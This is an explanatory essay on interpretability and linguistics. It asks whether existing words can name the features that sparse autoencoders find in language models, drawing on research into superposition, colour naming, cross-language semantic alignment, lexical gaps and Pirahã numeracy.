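# Can a Fixed Human Vocabulary Name the Concepts a Neural Network Learned?

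## What does it mean to name something a network has learned?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks. Researchers mostly report their findings in words, for example by saying that one part of a model responds to plural nouns, another to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to deception. Other people then reason from these descriptions, because hardly anyone can reason directly from the numbers.

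Training rewards a language model for predicting the next piece of text, so the model can learn any internal grouping that helps it predict, whether or not people have a word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words are inadequate for what networks learn and that people and machines need new ones. Their opponents hold that existing language is enough, because a longer description can replace a missing word.

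### Activations, neurons and features

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer while processing an input. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity because they hold the information the model is working with, but people can't read them directly. At some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a small computing unit in the network.

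One way to name what a network has learned is to go through its neurons one at a time and write down what each responds to. This works for some neurons, such as those in image-recognition networks that respond to curves and little else. It is harder for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server), so an accurate name for it would have to list all four.

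The usual explanation for this is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* starts from the idea that a network stores a property of its input as a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across the whole list of numbers. A feature here is a direction or pattern of this kind that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features occurred often, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it stored all five, as directions pointing from the centre of a pentagon to its corners. Neighbouring directions overlap a little, so each feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap causes little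 error. A list of *n* numbers allows only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues add that it is unclear how far findings from toy networks apply to real ones.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron that must help predict which of four equally likely outcomes will occur. If the neuron fires for only one outcome, the average prediction error (measured by log loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two unrelated outcomes, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Grouping unrelated outcomes gives better predictions, so training favours it even without superposition.

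Elhage and colleagues also considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but rejected this definition. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, and it would be odd not to call that a feature. They instead provisionally define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition is slightly circular, as they acknowledge, but it does not assume that people already have a name for every feature.

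### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and not neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant offset. The directions are the same for every input, but the strengths vary, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input.

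In a toy example, the activation is (1.7, 2.6), the offset is zero, and the SAE has four features. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives each feature a score. Here it multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results, but a real encoder has its own learned weights. The SAE then keeps the highest score and sets the rest to zero.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength kept |
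|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.7 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2.6 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |

The second half, the decoder, multiplies the remaining strength by its direction: 3.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.86, 2.48). This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.04. Keeping B instead would have given (0, 2.6) and an error of 2.89. Training repeats this over many activations and adjusts the encoder and the directions until the errors are small. Real SAEs keep dozens of features per activation instead of one, or limit the number by other means. Bricken and colleagues added a penalty on the total of the strengths, so training minimised the squared error plus λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

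That procedure uses no names for features, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction from a short list of them, whether or not a person could understand them. The reason to expect readable features is indirect. A single sentence involves only a few of the things text can be about, so a short list may well pick out those few. It often seems to do so. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features scored as more interpretable than the directions other methods found, though the scoring was automated.

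Researchers again disagree about how much SAEs improve on plain neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that around 200 neurons account for nearly all of how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects, an explanation about as compact as SAE features allow. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. In the late layers of the models studied, over half of all feature activity typically came from features that match a single neuron. Neurons were about as interpretable as learned features at their strongest activations, but less interpretable across their full range, because weaker activations mixed several themes. A word that suits a neuron's ten strongest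 examples may therefore be wrong for most of the occasions on which it is active. Neurons also did badly on fine detail. In a search for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best learned feature really did respond to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

SAE features are named after the SAE is trained. A person, or now more often another language model, reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and proposes what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, show a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" that responds to passages about Constantinople, Byzantine art and the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish. They treat going from features to concepts as a separate challenge from training the SAE.

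Some of what a network learns may have no meaning to name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object that the usual procedure presumes every feature has a meaning. They tested whether a feature's weights tie it to a coherent cluster of tokens (the words and word-pieces a model processes and produces), and only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. That number depends on cutoffs they chose, and a feature for some broad theme could fail the test and still be easy to name. Their more general point is stronger. A feature may do a job inside the network, such as changing which earlier words the next layer draws on, without standing for any topic. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

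### Concepts, words and descriptions

A concept is a way of grouping things. A word is one item in a language's lexicon, and a description is a combination of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) contrasts BIRD, which has its own word, with NOCTURNAL ANIMALS THAT LIVE IN TREES, which people can think about but can only express with a description.

A concept can exist without a word for it. Sperber and Wilson, in *The Mapping Between the Mental and the Public Lexicon*, point out that most English speakers have a concept of uncle-or-aunt, with many beliefs and expectations about such people, but no single word for it. They also describe recognising a friend's mood and knowing how it will affect her, without having a word for it or being able to describe it exactly. They guess that fewer than a dozen new words a year become established in a typical speech community,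 while one person may form a new concept several times a day. If that is even roughly right, people have far more concepts than words. Research on birds that hide food has found that they go back first for what will spoil soonest, which suggests that they sort food by kind and by how long it keeps. This makes it hard to maintain, as Donald Davidson and some other philosophers have, that a creature without language cannot have concepts at all.

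Interpretability researchers sometimes define "concept" more narrowly. Peng and colleagues identify concepts by natural-language descriptions, which is sensible for experiments. But that definition would be a poor one for asking whether language can cover what networks learn, because it would rule out from the start any concept that nobody could describe.

### Four grades of fit

Language can fit a learned concept more or less closely, and it helps to separate four grades.

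1. **One existing word fits.** Peng and colleagues list a feature with the label "Rabbit". The word fits only if the feature responds to rabbits and not to animals in general.
2. **A short phrase fits.** "Two-digit numbers in the 10–20 range" is another label on their list. English has no word for these numbers, and nobody misses one.
3. **Only a long description or a set of examples conveys it.** Hewitt and colleagues recount how researchers found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that human players lacked, and then taught them to four top grandmasters. It took a teaching procedure designed for the purpose.
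4. **No description that a person could learn from conveys it.** The philosopher Christopher Peacocke allows that there may be concepts human beings never acquire because of their intellectual limits.

A concept's grade depends on the language and the learner. SIBLING is grade 1 in English but grade 2 in French, which has no word for it, as Sperber and Wilson note. Players who had each won a world title could learn the AlphaZero concepts, but for a beginner those concepts would in effect be grade 4, at least for some years.

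Grade 4 is also much harder to establish than the others, for which a good label or a successful lesson is enough proof. Failing to label or teach a concept doesn't prove that it belongs in grade 4, because the cause may be a poor teacher, an impatient learner, or a feature that never picked out one concept.

### Two readings of "a fixed vocabulary"

Suppose a language has 10,000 words. If "a fixed vocabulary" means that list, there are only 10,000 possible names. The largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on one layer of one very small model has more features than that, so some features would have to share a name or have none. If the phrase means everything that speakers can say with those words, there are far more possible names. There are 10²⁰ five-word strings, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, names can be any length, so counting cannot show that they will run out.

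Under the list reading, only grade 1 is a success. Under the wider reading, grade 2 is also a success, and so is grade 3 when a description conveys the concept. Examples are an awkward case, because showing someone a set of chess positions points to a concept without putting it into words.

Much of the disagreement over new words disappears once the different readings are separated. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome" description. Their opponents concede that a single word is sometimes missing. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the practical question of whether people can think and work with long descriptions or need something shorter. A true grade 4 concept would be a problem for both sides. Anyone could coin a word for it, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer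 to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

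## How differently do human languages divide up the same meanings?

The evidence suggests that human languages partly agree on how to group things. People everywhere have similar eyes and bodies and live in the same physical world, so if all languages grouped things the same way, the groupings would probably reflect divisions that any capable learner would find, including a neural network. The more the groupings differ, the less reason there is to expect a network to have settled on the one behind an English word, since it is only one of several reasonable ways to sort the same things.

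### Colour

English has one main word for blue, while Italian has two for different shades, *azzurro* and *blu* (*Comparing Distributions of Color Words*). *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes two languages that differ more from English. In Zuni, the word for yellow also covers what English speakers call orange. Berinmo has one word for most of green and blue and another for parts of green, yellow and orange.

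In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the basic colour words of 20 languages. A language's basic colour words are the smallest set of simple words with which a speaker can name any colour. Berlin and Kay concluded that the differences between languages are less random than they look, because these words all draw on eleven universal categories and languages acquire them in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that 20 languages were too few, that Berlin and Kay had sometimes questioned only one speaker of a language, and that they had collected the data around San Francisco from people who also spoke English.

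In 1976, the World Color Survey began testing these conclusions properly. *World Color Survey* (Kay and Cook, 2015) describes how fieldworkers questioned an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, from 45 language families. They showed each speaker 330 coloured chips one at a time, in a fixed shuffled order, and asked for a short name for each. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black. The fieldworkers then showed the speaker all the chips together and asked them to point to the best example of each basic colour word.

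The languages differ mainly in how many basic colour words they have. Many have fewer than English, and so fewer boundaries between colours, but those boundaries tend to match English ones. The linguist John Lucy had argued that researchers who saw such patterns were reading their own categories into the data, so Kay and Terry Regier looked for a test that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. They calculated the centre of the range of colours that each word covers. Then they rotated each language's pattern of names around the colour circle by a random amount, which keeps the shape of the pattern but removes any tendency for different languages to put their words in the same place. The real centres clustered more tightly than those in any of the 1,000 rotated versions they made.

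People's choices of best example clustered even more tightly. Among languages with words roughly equivalent to red, yellow, green and blue, the average best examples differed slightly, much less than speakers of the same language differed from one another. Kay and Cook argue that Zuni and Berinmo also fit the general pattern when analyzed more closely, but they accept that a few other languages break it.

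### Trading complexity against accuracy

A larger colour vocabulary lets speakers name shades more precisely, but it takes more effort to learn. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, propose that real languages balance precision and ease of learning almost as well as possible, and that much of the variation in colour naming comes from languages balancing the two slightly differently.

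Their model has a speaker who wants to convey a colour to a listener with one word. U is the colour the speaker is thinking of. M is the speaker's mental representation of it, which is fuzzy, so the model treats it as a set of probabilities spread over similar colours. W is the word. The best naming system is the one that minimises

I(M;W) − βI(W;U)

The first term, I(M;W), is the system's complexity, which is the amount of information the word carries about the speaker's mental representation, and it increases with finer distinctions. The second term, I(W;U), is the accuracy, which is how much information the word gives the listener about the colour. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. The number β sets how much accuracy counts relative to complexity.

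As a toy example, suppose red, orange, green and blue are the only colours and are equally common. A speaker who sees red thinks of red with probability 0.9 and orange with probability 0.1, and the reverse is true for a speaker who sees orange. Green and blue are easier to confuse, so for them the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Total at β = 1.5 | Total at β = 3 |
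|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and orange / green and blue | 1 | 1 | **−0.50** | −2.00 |
| Red and green / orange and blue | 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| Red / orange / green and blue | 1.5 | 1.27 | −0.40 | **−2.30** |
| Four separate words | 2 | 1.36 | −0.04 | −2.08 |

In the second row, the two words are equally common, so the complexity is 1 bit. Before hearing the word, the listener has four equally likely colours to choose from, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards two remain, which is 1 bit, so the accuracy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

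The fourth row splits the word for red and orange into two, which raises the complexity to 1.5 bits. Half the time, the listener hears "red" or "orange" and has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, because the speaker's mental representation is fuzzy. The other half of the time, the listener hears the word for green and blue and has 1 bit left. The average is 0.73 bits, which gives an accuracy of 1.27 bits.

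Lower totals are better, so two words are best when β is 1.5 and three are best when it is 3. The system in which red shares a word with green is never best, because it is as complex as the warm–cool system but much less accurate. If each colour always gets the same word, two words are best for β between 1 and about 1.9, three up to about 5.3, and four beyond that. The word for red and orange splits first because those colours are easier to tell apart in this example. Raising β in the full model similarly produces new colour words in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed.

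For the real calculation, Zaslavsky and colleagues used the survey's 330 chips and a standard model of how similar colours look to people. They also let speakers use different words for the same colour on different occasions, as real speakers do. All the survey's languages came close to the theoretical limit. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) compared this account with an older one that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The languages' average distance from the optimum was 74% smaller under the new account.

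The same approach seems to work outside colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies it to names for containers and animals. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) suggests how efficient naming systems could arise without anybody planning them, as people repeatedly learn words from one another and use them to communicate. Kay and Cook mention a study that gives this some experimental support. Researchers fixed only the number of colour words and had people learn from one another in a chain, and the resulting systems were statistically close to real ones.

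The theory leaves much open, because a language can be efficient at any value of β. A language with one word for all 330 chips would count as efficient, and so would one with a separate word for each. According to Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, real languages all correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14, far from the upper end. What people need to talk about probably matters too. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues, in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, found that speakers of every language in the survey communicate warm colours better than cool ones. In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), Zaslavsky and colleagues argue that need works alongside perception.

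### Do translations mean the same thing?

Most vocabulary is harder to compare than colour words, because there is no equivalent of colour chips to show people. Even common words can have no exact equivalent in another language. Italian speakers use one verb, *lavare*, for cleaning clothes, faces and teeth, while English speakers wash their clothes and faces but brush their teeth. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan give this example in *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, an early version of a much larger project.

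In the full study, *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Thompson and colleagues compared words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They relied on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated from the contexts in which each word appears, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings from different languages can't be compared directly. Thompson and colleagues instead compared each word's relations to its neighbours:

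1. Take a word in one language, such as "beautiful", and find the 100 words closest to it among those with known translations.
2. Translate those neighbours into the other language, and measure how close they are to the translation of the original word, here French *beau*.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of similarities.
4. Repeat the process starting from the other language, and average the two correlations.

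The closest neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51), but their French translations score only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 with *beau*. The neighbours of *beau* include the French words for brother, father and uncle, probably because *beau-frère* means brother-in-law and *beau-père* means father-in-law. The low score for this pair therefore reflects real differences in how French and English speakers use the words, but it hardly shows that they have different ideas of beauty.

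Number words, names of days and seasons, and family words such as "daughter" and "aunt" aligned best across languages, scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. Words for the house, for basic actions and technology, and for motion aligned worst. Scores for common natural things varied a lot. "Dog" scored 0.37 and "water" 0.28, but "feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12. These numbers look low partly because the measure is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average was 0.53.

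Surprisingly, "daughter" aligns better across languages than "feather". Thompson and colleagues had reasoned that concrete words should align best if words simply name divisions that everyone can see, but they found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment. They suggest that alignment depends on the internal structure of a group of related words. Anyone who counts in tens will relate "five" to "ten" in the same way, whatever the words sound like, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise close family relations. Danish number words that come from an old system of counting in twenties, such as *halvfjerds* (70, from 3.5 × 20), align less well with other languages than the regular Danish ones do.

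The differences were also partly predictable, which would be unlikely if they came from random error. Languages aligned better if they were historically related or if their speakers lived closer together or had similar cultures. Together, these factors accounted for about 36% of the variation between languages. The link with culture remained after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and history.

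It is less clear how well the scores measure meaning. They correlated only modestly with people's ratings of how similar translations are (0.33 for Dutch and English, 0.29 for Japanese and English). In *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, Karidi, Grossman and Abend tested this type of measure in 16 languages against a database of family relations that have a single word in some languages and none in others. Scores from ordinary word embeddings did not track these known gaps, but scores from newer embeddings that take account of the surrounding sentence did. The 2020 rankings are therefore better evidence of how people use words than of which concepts a language has no word for.

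Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reached a different conclusion about concrete words from Thompson and colleagues. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. After sorting words into ten groups by concreteness, they found that the more concrete groups were more similar across languages, with a correlation of about 0.8 between concreteness and similarity in both sets of texts. The correlation is between group averages, so concreteness would predict much less about any single word. Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of words and comparisons. They sampled 10,000 words and compared each with all the others, instead of only with its 100 closest neighbours.

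Their main finding was that languages agree fairly well on which words belong together, such as words about food or religion, but agree less on how these clusters relate to one another. Poor translation can't explain the result, because everyone wrote their essays in English on the same 28 topics. Traces of the writers' native languages showed even in the highest-scoring essays, though less than in the weak ones. Two fluent readers may therefore connect the same English word with rather different things.

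Researchers at Beijing Normal University and Peking University found more in common between languages when they compared words on a few broad dimensions (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*). They chose 13 that earlier brain research had linked to particular kinds of neural activity. Seven concern the senses and movement: colour, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch and bodily action. The other six are time, space, number, thinking, emotion and social life. To place a word on the colour dimension, they measured how close its embedding was to those of words such as "red" and "blue".

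Fu and colleagues applied several methods to the same embeddings from 53 languages, which makes their results easy to compare:

| What each word is compared with | Average similarity between languages |
|---|---|
| Its 100 nearest neighbours | 0.33 |
| 100 common descriptive features, such as "round" | 0.35 |
| The whole vocabulary | 0.42 |
| The 13 dimensions | 0.63 |

The numbers are correlations on an adjusted scale. Reducing meanings to a few dimensions might itself raise the correlations somewhat, but randomly chosen sets of 13 dimensions rarely did as well. Ratings by 253 speakers of eight languages gave similar results. A pattern common to all the raters accounted for about 66% of the variation in their scores for 207 concepts, and the raters' language accounted for about 4%.

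Much of the apparent conflict between these studies therefore comes from how finely they compare meanings. Languages look more alike when studies compare whether a word has more to do with taste or with time than when they compare exactly which words it is used with. Two words can have almost the same 13 scores and still mean different things, so broad agreement does not guarantee that a word in one language will match a single word in another.

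The studies also disagree about causes. In the embedding data, Fu and colleagues found that climate and linguistic history each helped explain the remaining differences, while cultural similarity had no significant effect of its own. Climate was also the strongest predictor in the ratings, but eight languages provide only 28 pairs to compare, and climate is hard to separate from other things that vary by region.

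### The argument about snow

The best-known claim about vocabulary is that Inuit languages have a huge number of words for snow. Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’* reports that the anthropologist Franz Boas returned from Baffin Island in 1884 having counted four. Others exaggerated the number as they repeated it, and by 1984 it had reached 100 in a *New York Times* editorial. The linguist Laura Martin traced how the story had grown, and her fellow linguist Geoffrey Pullum called it a hoax.

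Comparing vocabularies is hard partly because it requires deciding what counts as a word. According to the background in Language Log's *Linguistic relativity*, Inuit languages have about as many roots for snow as English does, but their speakers can modify a root in many more ways within a single word. The Inuit total could therefore be very large if whole words are counted instead of roots.

In *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025), Temuulen Khishigsuren and colleagues used 1,574 dictionaries that translate between English and 616 other languages. They measured what share of each dictionary was taken up by a concept such as snow or horses. To check their method, they tested it on 163 earlier claims that a certain language is rich in words for a certain subject, and it confirmed 147 of them, according to the abstract on Language Log.

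Snow was among the successes. *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?* (Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Eastern Canadian Inuktitut had the highest score for snow of all 616 languages, and that the other two Inuit languages in the data also scored high. The examples include *apingaut*, "first snow fall", and *kikalukpok*, "noisy walking on hard snow". The second describes a way of walking, but the method still picks it up because it looks for words whose definitions mention snow, whether or not they name a kind of snow. The result supports the idea that Inuit languages have an unusually rich snow vocabulary, but it doesn't establish how many snow words they have, and Pullum's complaint about invented numbers still stands.

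Frequent exposure to something is only one reason a language may have words for it. Some of the languages that rank highest for rain vocabulary come from southern Africa, which is only moderately rainy. Speakers of East Taa, for whom rain is scarce and welcome, have a respectful way of addressing thunder because it brings rain. Several Oceanic languages have precise words for smells, such as Marshallese *jatbo*, "smell of damp clothing". The linguist Lynne Murphy told Scientific American that English speakers can say the same thing in four words, and that they would shorten the phrase if they needed it often enough.

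Kemp and colleagues warn against trusting individual scores without checking the dictionaries, and they worry that people will use the results to support stereotypes. Because of copyright, they could see only how often each word appeared, so a mention of "horse" might come from an example sentence for an unrelated term. For Plautdietsch, a form of Low German, the method picked out the words for "of", "the" and "and". The dictionaries are also uneven, and some are centuries old and reflect what missionaries or traders wanted to know. Every dictionary has English on one side, so the method can only find concepts that English words pick out. This seriously limits its use for finding distinctions that English lacks.

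### Limits that a network need not share

Vocabularies differ a good deal between languages, but three things limit the variation. People perceive the world in similar ways, so colour words in different languages cluster around the same colours. They coin words for what they need to talk about, such as snow, rain or the smell of damp clothing. Each extra word takes effort to learn and remember, so people express most distinctions with phrases.

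Chaabouni and colleagues studied where the last of these limits comes from by having pairs of neural networks invent colour words. One network saw a colour from the survey and sent a single word to the other, which had to pick that colour out of two. The networks had 1,024 words available, enough to name each of the 330 colours separately, but they developed small vocabularies that were about as efficient as human ones. More complex vocabularies would have let them make fewer mistakes.

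The explanation seems to lie in the use of separate words, not in anything peculiar to human brains. Networks that had to communicate in such words developed human-like categories. When Chaabouni and colleagues changed the training so that the networks could send something closer to continuous numbers, the naming systems became less human-like and more complex. In the most continuous setting, they also became clearly less efficient.

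That restriction doesn't apply inside a language model, because activations are lists of continuous numbers. The model has other limits, such as the size of those lists, but its features don't have to be pronounceable or teachable to a child. They also serve a different purpose, because training rewards prediction. The strongest reason to expect some overlap with human concepts is that people wrote the training text using the categories of their languages.

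## When a language lacks a word, can a phrase always stand in for it?

Arabic has a single word for a mother's sister, *khala*. English has no such word, but an English speaker can say "my mother's sister." Cases like this suggest that speakers can always use a phrase in place of a missing word. Philosophers use the term effability for the claim that every natural language has a sentence to express any thought a person can have. This claim is easy to defend for words like *khala*, but harder to defend for exact numbers and the smell of coffee.

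### Counting missing words

A lexical gap is a concept that has a single word in one language but not in another. Researchers disagree about whether an established phrase can fill the gap. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, accept only a single word. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, also accept fixed expressions that people use often, so they count a gap only where speakers have to make up a phrase for the occasion.

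| Concept | Single word elsewhere | English expression | Gap on the strict view? | Gap on the loose view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother or sister | Hungarian *testvér* | sibling | No | No |
| Elder brother | Mongolian *akh* | elder brother | Yes | No |
| Father's elder brother | Northern Sami *eahki* | father's elder brother | Yes | Yes |

The loose view requires more judgement. Khishigsuren and colleagues accept "little brother" as a fixed expression but not "female cousin", and they admit that native speakers may disagree about "paternal uncle". They also ignore words that hardly anyone knows, such as "nibling" for a niece or nephew. Borrowed words are also hard to classify. *Crowdsourcing lexical diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2025) lists English as having no word for the firm texture of well-cooked pasta, although many English speakers call it *al dente*.

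Even on the loose view, languages have many gaps. Khishigsuren and colleagues listed 198 concepts for relatives, from grandparents to cousins, and inferred 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. English had 154 gaps and only 32 words or fixed expressions. English speakers seem to have little difficulty talking about their families, so most of these gaps are probably harmless. The list includes very specific concepts, such as the one expressed by an Aleut word that a woman uses for her father's brother's daughter, and any language was bound to lack words for most of them.

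The number of gaps also depends on the direction of comparison. Khalilia and colleagues asked native speakers to compare food words and found 1,532 gaps in Arabic and 608 in English. These totals depend partly on which words the researchers put on each list, so they don't show that English is better for talking about food.

One language often expresses with a phrase what another expresses with a word. French speakers say *monter* where English speakers say "go up". Rognan and Beekhuizen (2025), in *A discovery procedure for synlexification patterns in the world's languages*, searched 198 Bible translations for such differences. In 34 of them, the translation of the English verb "sail" regularly combined a word for going with a word for a boat.

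### Having to say too much

A missing word can also force speakers to add information. Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian have no general word for a brother, according to Khishigsuren and colleagues, and their speakers normally specify whether he is older or younger. In December 2021 the researchers gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me." The Russian translation was correct, because Russian has an equivalent of "brother". In the translations into the other four languages, the speaker's elder brother was three years younger than the speaker, and the Korean version also implied that the speaker was male.

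All four languages could have expressed the thought. The sentence shows that the brother is younger, so a careful translator would have chosen the word for a younger brother. "My brother is a doctor" is harder to translate because it doesn't indicate his age. A translator into Hungarian could use the word for a sibling, but that would leave out his sex. "My elder or younger brother" keeps all the information but draws attention to an age difference that the English speaker never mentioned. This example fits the linguist Roman Jakobson's view that languages differ mainly in what they oblige speakers to say, and much less in what they allow them to say.

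Khishigsuren and colleagues then translated 50 English sentences about relatives into the same five languages. They measured each error by counting the steps between concepts. Confusing an elder brother with a younger one scored two, with one step up to "brother" and one back down. In every language, the average error was larger for sentences containing gaps (from 1.00 in Russian to 1.58 in Korean) than for the full set (from 0.34 to 1.12). Some of this difference was unavoidable, because where no exact equivalent exists, even the best single word is at least one step away.

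Khalilia and colleagues report that Google Translate and ChatGPT both turned "do not give cider to your child" into Arabic advice against apple juice, losing the warning about alcohol. Arabic speakers could describe cider as an alcoholic drink made from apples, but the systems used the nearest familiar expression instead.

Emotion words are harder to study than family words because there is no agreed scheme for relating one emotion to another. Jung and colleagues looked for Korean and English emotion words that have no equivalent in the other language by measuring how close each word is to its nearest neighbour in that language. They began with a hand-checked list of adjectives that people can use in sentences such as "I am sad." The list had 209 Korean words with an English equivalent and 19 without, and 235 English words with a Korean equivalent and 27 without. They took embeddings of these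 words from language models trained on both languages, using several models, layers and ways of adjusting the embeddings.

They expected gap words to have more distant neighbours, and this was true in 94% of the 4,000 comparisons they ran from Korean and 97% of those from English. They then trained a classifier to estimate how likely each word was to be a gap. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen gap word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary word, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, missing only "lovesick" in English.

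These results are promising but fragile. The classifier also flagged many ordinary words, so Jung and colleagues recommend using it to shorten the list a bilingual expert has to check. The gap words are few and come from one subject and one pair of languages. The researchers chose the classifier's settings after trying several, and with some other settings it identified only 11 of the Korean gap words and 19 of the English ones. The study suggests that gaps come in degrees, since some words without an equivalent have a much closer neighbour than others.

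### What a missing word costs

*Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* (Rissman, Liu and Lupyan, 2023) measured how well phrases replace missing words. The researchers chose ten English category words with no common Chinese equivalent, such as "beverages", and ten Chinese ones with no common English equivalent, such as *tiáowèipǐn*, which covers salt, sugar, vinegar and other things people season food with. One person saw a grid of nine words, three of them highlighted, and wrote a clue for those three. Another person saw the grid without the highlighting and used the clue to pick them out. For "beverages", the highlighted words might be wine, coffee and juice, with vinegar and oil among the distractors.

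People given a clue found 87% or 88% of the highlighted words when their own language had a word for the category, and 82% or 83% when it did not. Lacking the word therefore made a small difference. Clue-writers who had the word used it only about a third of the time. When they left it out, their clues worked no better than those from writers who lacked the word, though some worked perfectly, such as "salty foods without a bun" for French fries, onion rings and chicken wings.

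Phrases might do better outside the experiment, because its English clues averaged 2.2 words and the other person could not ask what they meant. Longer clues were no more successful overall, however, which suggests that brevity is not a word's only advantage. People who know the word "appetizers" already roughly agree on what it covers, whereas someone hearing a new phrase has to work out which things the speaker had in mind.

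Having a word for a category did not seem to change how people saw the things in it. Rissman and colleagues asked other speakers of both languages how similar the items were, and the ratings did not differ reliably between speakers whose language had a word for the category and those whose language did not. Chinese has one word for mountains, valleys, rivers and similar features, but English speakers found them about as similar to one another as Chinese speakers did. The researchers acknowledge that the test might have missed a small effect.

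### Missing words and missing concepts

English speakers can describe a category like *tiáowèipǐn* even though they have no word for it. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, are a harder case because their language may have no way to express an exact number.

In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon reported that the Pirahã had words for roughly one, roughly two and many, and never combined them to make larger numbers. He tested seven people, and most of the data came from four men. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked participants to lay out a matching row. They were right about three-quarters of the time with larger rows, and did much worse when the task was harder or they saw the objects only briefly. Their answers were close to the right number on average, and their errors grew in proportion to it, as happens when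 people estimate instead of counting. Gordon concluded that Pirahã cannot be translated exactly into languages with counting systems, and that this might be a rare case of a language determining what its speakers can think.

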